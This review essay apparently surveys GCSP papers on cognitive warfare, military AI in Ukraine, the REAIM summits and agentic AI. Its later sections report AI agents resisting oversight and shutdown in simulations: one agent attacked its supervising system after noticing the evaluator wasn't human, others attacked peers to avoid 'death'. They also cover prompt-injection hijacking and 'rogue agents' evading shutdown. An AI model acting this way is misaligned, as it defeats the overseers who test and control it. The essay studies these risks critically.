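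The obstacle to controlling drones through a brain interface is different. A healthy operator can already use a handheld controller, so the interface would have to be faster or more reliable to be worth using. Access to the brain is not the problem, because a soldier can consent to wearing a headset. An interface could help one person supervise many drones, for instance by detecting when the operator is overloaded. But the case for connecting drones to a brain gets weaker if they become autonomous enough to need little steering.

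### Cognitive warfare

Most of *Peace of Mind* concerns attacks that need no access to the brain. Rickli and colleagues define cognitive warfare as any subversion operation that aims to achieve strategic objectives by affecting how individuals or populations understand things and make decisions. They distinguish it from information warfare, which tries to control the flow of information rather than how people respond to it. A government wages information warfare when it jams a radio station, and cognitive warfare when it studies which listeners are angry and sends each of them a message to make them angrier.

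Their argument builds on security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer's work on why subversion usually falls short. Subversion takes a lot of money and organisation, has to reach a large audience to matter, and has to suit the people it targets. Reaching more people normally means knowing less about each of them. Rickli and his co-authors contend that AI removes all these limits at once, because algorithms can profile a whole population, write a different message for each person and adjust it based on their response.

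The account of falling costs is plausible, but cheap messages are not necessarily persuasive. The main example is Russian interference in the 2016 US election, in which accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency drew more than 263 million engagements on Facebook and Instagram. However, an engagement may be a click by someone who already agreed. The three authors admit that the effects of such operations are hard to quantify, and that disinformation and cyber-attacks have a mixed record of achieving strategic aims, including in Ukraine. Their claim that cognitive warfare will become an effective alternative to force is therefore a prediction about technology that past campaigns do little to support.

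They want states to develop "subversion control", a counterpart to arms control with rules of responsible behaviour, red lines and bans. They also recommend regulating AI and neurotechnology, building resilience starting in basic schooling, watching for new technologies earlier, and doing more research, including on what should count as an "attack" or an "injury" to the mind.

States would have to answer that last question first, because they can't ban an attack that they can't define. A definition broad enough to cover covert Russian accounts might also cover a foreign broadcaster that a democracy funds to weaken a dictatorship. Verification would be just as difficult. Rickli and his co-authors stress that the attacker can plausibly deny involvement and that the victim may not notice the attack. These are good reasons to want a treaty, but also to expect cheating. Narrower promises, such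 as not interfering with vote counting, would be easier to define and check.

### The Romanian election and cognitive security

GCSP's *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025), by Rickli and Tobias Knappe, opens with Romania's 2024 presidential election. The country's constitutional court annulled the election on 6 December, twelve days after Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round. Declassified Romanian intelligence suggested Russian interference, which Russia denies, and reports attributed much of Georgescu's rise to artificial accounts on platforms such as TikTok.

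They argue for deterrence by denial, which means convincing an adversary that an attack will fail. To achieve it, a society needs "cognitive security", a condition in which malign influence cannot alter how people think. No society will ever fully reach that condition, so it makes more sense as a direction than as a goal. They propose four measures:

- **Public awareness.** Sweden's government publishes a handbook, *Don't Be Fooled*, that teaches citizens of any age to compare sources.
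- **Education.** Finland teaches children about disinformation from primary school. Rickli and Knappe also cite a study in which training showed signs of working after as little as three minutes.
- **Technology that rewards agreement.** Taiwan has used Polis, an open-source platform for public debate on legislation, which they contrast with platforms that profit from polarisation.
- **Regulation.** Governments should protect privacy and counter the weaponisation of new technology, and consider neurorights.

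These measures are sensible and mostly cheap, but they don't fit the Romanian case very well. Schooling takes years to have an effect, and signs of learning after three minutes of training may not last until polling day. If fake accounts drove Georgescu's rise, the obvious remedy is to make platforms find and remove networks of such accounts during an election campaign. Rickli and Knappe don't propose this, and the regulatory example they develop is neurorights, which would have made no difference on TikTok. It is also unclear how many votes the operation changed. An intelligence service can show that an operation took place much more easily than it can show that it changed the result, but a court that annuls a vote needs to persuade the public that the result was changed, or something close to that.

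Some of Rickli and Knappe's other evidence is weaker still. They report that the average person now meets more than ten online scams a day, including around three deepfake videos, and link to McAfee, a security company that sells protection against scams. Most scammers want money and have no strategic objective, so their work isn't cognitive warfare by the definition in *Peace of Mind*. Rickli and Knappe also call disinformation a new kind of WMD, a weapon of "mass disinformation". The pun makes disinformation sound comparable to the pandemics that Esvelt describes, and nothing in their evidence supports that comparison.

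### Is it a new kind of warfare?

In *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective*, Marsili (2025) traces the ambitions of cognitive warfare through the leaflets and radio broadcasts of the Second World War and the Cold War stations Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, which also tried to influence an adversary's population without open fighting. Sceptics can object that cognitive warfare is therefore propaganda under a new name, and Marsili notes critics' worry that the succession of labels (information, hybrid and now cognitive warfare) causes confusion. He nevertheless identifies scale, speed and personalisation as new, and reserves the term for operations that use them to manipulate what people see.

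The objection is right about the aim and the basic method. It most weakens the claim that the mind is a new domain of war that needs its own body of law. States have tried to influence each other's populations for a century without agreeing on such a law, often because they wanted to keep doing it themselves. The objection doesn't weaken the case for education and good journalism, which should help against a leaflet as much as against a chatbot. The value of the new label depends on whether a message tailored to one person persuades much better than the same message sent to everyone. Researchers can test that by experiment, which would be more useful than the further work on definitions that Rickli and colleagues call for.

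## Military AI from the war in Ukraine to AI agents, 2022 to 2026

As the Polymath Initiative's first AI fellow, Scott-Hayward (2022) argued in *Securing AI-based Security Systems* that AI used to guard a computer network or identify targets gives attackers something new to attack. An adversary can corrupt the examples a system learns from, or disguise an intrusion so that the system classifies it as ordinary traffic. The same kind of mistake could cause an autonomous weapon to attack the wrong target.

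Developers can harden a system by training it on disguised attacks with the correct labels, but in 2022 they did so only ad hoc. Scott-Hayward wanted standard tests, with evidence of robustness as a minimum condition for accepting any AI-based security system. Requiring that evidence before acceptance makes sense, because buyers have the most leverage before they pay. She pointed to internet-connected devices, which were in wide use long before they had security standards.

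She acknowledged that a hardened system may resist only the attacks its testers thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Passing the tests therefore has limited value in war, and armies would have to repeat them for as long as they used the system.

### Lessons from Ukraine

Two years later, in *The War in Ukraine*, Rickli and Mantellassi (2024) compared predictions about military technology with what happened in the war. They sorted experts on military AI into enthusiasts, who expect it to transform warfare and perhaps the nature of war itself; deniers, who think it is too immature and unreliable to do so; and pragmatists, who expect more limited change. Their findings place them among the pragmatists. Deniers and pragmatists may disagree less than the labels suggest, since both could expect little change over the next five years.

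Drones made the most visible difference. By one estimate, they found 86 per cent of the targets Ukraine identified. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers before the war and up to 200 by early 2024, when it planned to build a million first-person-view drones in a year. A pilot steers these through an onboard camera, and the success rate ranged from 10 to 80 per cent depending on the pilot's skill. About 90 per cent of drones never came back, and the average drone lasted three to six flights. Artillery, which drones helped to aim, still caused more than 70 per cent of casualties.

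AI mattered mainly for processing information. Ukraine's GIS Arta software collects reports from drones, phones and rangefinders and passes each target to the most suitable gun nearby, which cut the time from request to firing almost tenfold. But matching targets to guns needn't involve machine learning, so this is doubtful evidence about AI. A more relevant example is the Saker Scout drone, which can recognise 64 types of Russian military object and reportedly attacked without a human operator when jamming cut the link. However, Rickli and Mantellassi note that soldiers uploaded much of the battlefield data by hand and that Ukrainian units still fired on their own side.

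Cyber operations did not cause the catastrophe some had predicted. Researchers had counted 636 attacks on Ukraine and 331 on Russia by December 2023, most of which blocked websites or leaked stolen data. Good Ukrainian defences and help from companies such as Microsoft explain part of this, but the time needed to prepare attacks explains more. Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016 took 19 months and two and a half years to plan, respectively, far too slow for a front that can move in days. Rickli and Mantellassi therefore see cyber operations as a tool of subversion, best prepared before a war starts.

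The information war had more effect on the fighting. In the first week, TikTok videos tagged with the names of the two countries drew more than 40 billion views. Ukraine won over Western publics, whose governments then sent the weapons it came to depend on. Russia's account did better in countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. A deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms fooled few people.

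Rickli and Mantellassi conclude that technology cannot decide a war on its own. Ammunition, armour, logistics and trained soldiers still matter most, and a technical advantage lasts only until the enemy adapts. They compare Ukraine's autumn 2022 counter-offensive, when its mix of drones, software and surprise worked against thinly held lines, with that of 2023, when the same mix failed against minefields and trenches. The comparison supports their conclusion less clearly than they suggest, because in 2023 Ukraine also had Western tanks that it had lacked the year before. It shows that the effectiveness of any weapon, old or new, depends on the conditions in which it is used.

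They also admit that one unfinished war is a narrow basis for general lessons. The phrase "on its own" makes the conclusion very hard to refute, since no weapon has ever won a war without people and supplies. The more useful question is how much new technology matters compared with the old.

### Two more years of evidence

The programme has published more on military AI since 2024. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) describe Ukraine's Operation Spider Web of June 2025, in which cheap drones damaged dozens of Russian aircraft, including strategic bombers. They put the damage at seven billion dollars, or 50,000 to 100,000 times the cost of the operation. That implies a total cost of 70,000 to 140,000 dollars, which could cover the drones but hardly the planning and transport. Even if the operation cost a hundred times as much, the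 damage would still be 500 to 1,000 times the cost.

In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had taken an enemy position without infantry. Two years earlier, Rickli and Mantellassi had endorsed the view that drones cannot seize and hold ground. That view now needs qualifying, although the machines had human pilots and took only one position.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, the US military reportedly used Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir that incorporates Anthropic's Claude model, to propose and rank hundreds of targets. It struck around a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. At that rate, ten reviewers working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target, though planners may have vetted many of them in advance. These figures indicate the system's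 speed but don't measure how accurately it chose targets.

The Iran campaign supports a narrow reading of the 2024 conclusion, because the software chose targets that only a large conventional arsenal could hit. But Rickli and Mantellassi also wrote that emerging technology plays a mostly "marginal" role in intense wars, which is no longer true.

### The REAIM summits

The cluster has taken this work to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea. The summits bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*). States can endorse a non-binding closing document.

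Rickli moderated a panel at each of the three. The first panel, in The Hague in February 2023, was on drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. GCSP's *Swarming and the future of warfare* (2023) predicted that swarms would spread to armies and non-state groups over the coming decades and prove "immensely disruptive". Three years later, Rickli and Knappe knew of no documented attack in which drones had worked out their tactics together. In a Chinese test, one human operator still controlled more than 200 drones.

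A panel in Seoul in September 2024 discussed the convergence of AI with neurotechnology and synthetic biology. According to GCSP's *Impacts of AI Technological Convergence on International Security* (2025), the panel proposed regular scientific reviews within existing treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, a group of scientific experts, and an international neurotechnology centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. The panellists thought it too early to regulate neurotechnology. They also complained that arms control has no dedicated forum for AI, which is only partly true because the UN talks on autonomous weapons cover one important use. All the speakers were GCSP fellows or staff, so serious disagreement was unlikely.

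The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026 and included a panel on AI agents. The official programme lists Knappe, the Polymath fellows Fred Heiding and Nicole Nichols, and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI among the speakers (REAIM, 2026).

The summit produced a document called "Pathways to Action", which affirms that international law applies to military AI and calls for national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. Only 40 of the 85 states present had endorsed it by late February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. More than 50 states had endorsed the 2023 document, and more than 60 had endorsed the 2024 one. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 documents but not the 2026 one, while China endorsed only the 2023 document.

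RSIS researchers Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu blame lost momentum after the organisers postponed the summit from 2025, and worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe. They reject the explanation that a parallel process in the UN General Assembly drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. Although this shows that the sponsors saw no rivalry between the two processes, other governments may have, and a small foreign ministry might well prefer the forum where every state has a seat.

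The document also left out three of the five main recommendations of REAIM's expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear launch decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. The nuclear omission was predictable, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

### What makes an AI system an agent

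Rickli and Knappe published their study of agentic AI two months after the summit. They adopt a definition of agentic AI as "autonomous systems designed to pursue complex goals with minimal human intervention", and distinguish autonomy, the power to act independently, from agency. A system has more agency when its surroundings and goals are more complex, it needs less supervision and it adapts better. AlphaGo, which beat human champions at the board game Go, was autonomous within the game but had little agency because it could do nothing else.

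Current agents use a large language model to reason and plan. Other components gather information, carry out actions through software or machinery, and learn from the results. People still set the broad goals. Because agency comes in degrees, lawmakers have no obvious point under the definition at which a chatbot becomes an agent, and sellers exploit this vagueness. One 2025 report found that only about 130 of the thousands of companies advertising agents had real agents.

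Rickli and Knappe group military uses by what AI does for an army and by how soon they expect each use:

| Expected timing | Analysing information | Adding force | Disrupting the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already demonstrated | Some functions in controlled experiments | Partly autonomous cyber attacks | Malware that adapts in limited ways |
| One to three years | Battlefield awareness, decision support, planning, war games | Writing military software; fully autonomous cyber attacks | Autonomous influence operations |
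| More than three years | None listed | Fully autonomous weapons, physical defence, human–machine teams in combat | Adaptive malware, true swarms, biological risks |

The timings are sensibly cautious about weapons but seem too late for analysis. Rickli and Knappe report that a language model was already ranking targets in Iran, yet their table puts better decision support one to three years away. This may be because Maven only made suggestions and so wasn't fully agentic, but they don't say so.

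### A planning system at work

In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired the company Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a planning system in which agents run war games and refine plans. Suppose that a commander asks a system of this kind to resupply a brigade within two days:

1. One agent collects data on fuel, ammunition, weather, roads and bridges.
2. A second divides the order into tasks and drafts several routes and timetables.
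3. A third plays the enemy and looks for places where convoys would be exposed.
4. A fourth compares the plans and ranks them.
5. An officer chooses one. The system sends out the orders and proposes changes if a road closes.

Military decision cycles often take 24 to 72 hours. If the agents finish in ten minutes and officers spend four hours checking the result, the army still saves most of a day. The checking matters because each agent builds on the previous one's work. If each of the four agents is correct 95 per cent of the time and nobody catches the errors, the final plan is sound only 81 per cent of the time. An enemy could also plant a false report that a bridge is intact, and every later step would rely on it. An officer who always approves the top-ranked plan provides no protection against these errors.

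### The risks and the price of security

Rickli and Knappe separate risks that agents amplify from those that are specific to agents. The amplified risks also exist in other AI: invented facts, bias, polluted data, opaque reasoning, goals that diverge from the user's, leaks of sensitive information, criminal misuse and high cost. An agent makes them worse by acting on its mistakes. Opaque reasoning is a particular problem for armies because the laws of war require someone to answer for an unlawful attack.

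The agent-specific risks come mostly from agents' connections to other systems and to each other. Hidden instructions on a web page can hijack an agent that reads it, and impostors can pose as trusted agents. Systems from different suppliers may fail to work together. Groups of agents can also behave in ways that did not appear when each was tested alone. Agents may also deceive people or resist oversight. In one simulation, agents abandoned their tasks to avoid their own "deaths" and attacked others for energy. In another, some models chose to strike first with nuclear weapons. Such experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur outside an artificial scenario. The paper also retells the story of a US Air Force drone that killed its operator in a simulation, which the Air Force confirmed was only a thought experiment.

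These risks create a trade-off between autonomy and security. An agent that can access every database and issue orders is very capable, but anyone who takes control of it gains the same powers. Limiting its access or monitoring it closely reduces the danger, but also the speed and independence that made it attractive. Rickli and Knappe are right about the tension, but how serious it is depends on the task. The resupply system would lose little if a person had to approve its orders, while a system that intercepts incoming missiles may not have time to wait for approval. Better testing can also ease the trade-off, because commanders can safely delegate more to an agent with a good record.

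According to SIPRI, Boulanin examined at the A Coruña panel whether agentic AI poses fundamentally new challenges for peace and security. Most of the risks in Rickli and Knappe's paper are not new in kind. Scott-Hayward described deceptive inputs in 2022, and in 2010 automated trading programs triggered one another in a "flash crash" that briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value. The main change is in the consequences, since deceiving an agent may lead to a wrong action rather than just the wrong answer a chatbot would give.

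Among the risks of AI agents, resistance to oversight is the most plausibly new. Weapons testing relies on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in trials as in service. Missiles don't behave differently when engineers are watching, but Rickli and Knappe cite an experiment in which an agent attacked the system supervising it after noticing that its evaluator wasn't human. If agents can recognise a test, passing it is weaker evidence of how they will behave in service.

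### Recommendations, and whether they came in time

Rickli and Knappe address their advice to three groups:

- Governments that want agents in critical decisions should set conditions for buying them, share information openly, and establish human oversight and rules on what to delegate.
- Armed forces should attack their own systems to find weaknesses, defend against enemy agents, invest in simulated and physical testing, build trust between operators and agents, and update their doctrine.
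- Policymakers should agree on definitions, standardise evaluations and risk assessments, monitor and report incidents, restrict misuse, and cooperate internationally so that rules don't fragment.

They want all three to rethink cyber security around the weaknesses of AI agents and pay for better protection. They also want industry, researchers and the public involved.

The purchasing conditions are the most practical recommendation because a defence ministry can impose them, like Scott-Hayward's minimum standard, without waiting for a treaty. "Building trust" is a poor goal by itself, since operators also need to know when to distrust an agent, and the paper warns that they may rely on agents too much. The bigger weakness is that an army could follow all the recommendations and still deploy agents anywhere, even in nuclear command. Elsewhere in the paper, Rickli and Knappe mention banning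 some uses if agents can't meet legal requirements, but they consider such bans unlikely.

The paper urges governments to act before anyone deploys agents at scale. In business, it was largely too late for that by April 2026. Rickli and Knappe themselves report that the consulting firm McKinsey was using more than 12,000 agents, although they question how agentic such products are. In January the Pentagon had signed a $5.6 billion contract with the software company Salesforce, partly to speed up the army's use of agents.

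Their evidence of agents' limits was also soon out of date. They cite an experiment with a company staffed by AI, in which the best agents completed a quarter of their tasks. By late 2026, agents often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rickli and Knappe had reason to expect this, because they also cite a study by the research group METR. It found that the length of programming tasks AI could complete alone, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling every seven months.

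The call was still timely for weapons and command systems. Rickli and Knappe had found no documented case of a fully autonomous weapon in use, and armed forces usually test equipment for years before relying on it. Competition could shorten that testing, which is a reason to set the purchasing conditions first.

### The director's support for a global compact

In August 2026, in a debate marking the launch of *The Essential Convergence*, GCSP director Thomas Greminger backed the report's proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks. The GCSP published his statement in *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) with a disclaimer that the views are the author's own, so his support does not make the compact a policy of the Centre or its member states.

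Under the compact, states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together. Greminger called this "a rather light form of regulation" and argued that even rivals can cooperate if they fear the same thing. He noted that China and the United States were apparently exploring ways to keep malign actors away from the most powerful models. He added that states with very different world views had recently agreed on a cybercrime convention and an ocean conservation treaty.

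Those treaties show that multilateral diplomacy can still produce agreements, but neither required a great power to hold back in a race it hopes to win. REAIM is a closer comparison, because China and the United States both endorsed its non-binding text in 2023 but by 2026 neither would. Both governments benefit from keeping powerful models from criminals, but they would be much harder to persuade to restrict their own models, so a compact would probably cover theft and misuse before dangerous development.

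The cluster has written about losing control of advanced AI. Rickli and Knappe use the term "rogue agents" for misaligned agents that cause harm outside human control. They warn that such agents could coordinate many copies of themselves, gain capabilities over time and evade shutdown, and that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them. Their most extreme examples are biological harm and, more speculatively, agents in nuclear command. But the discussion is short, and the recommendations contain little on the problem beyond general human oversight. They omit two measures that a compact on extreme risks would need: limits on self-improvement and a requirement that developers prove they can shut an agent down.
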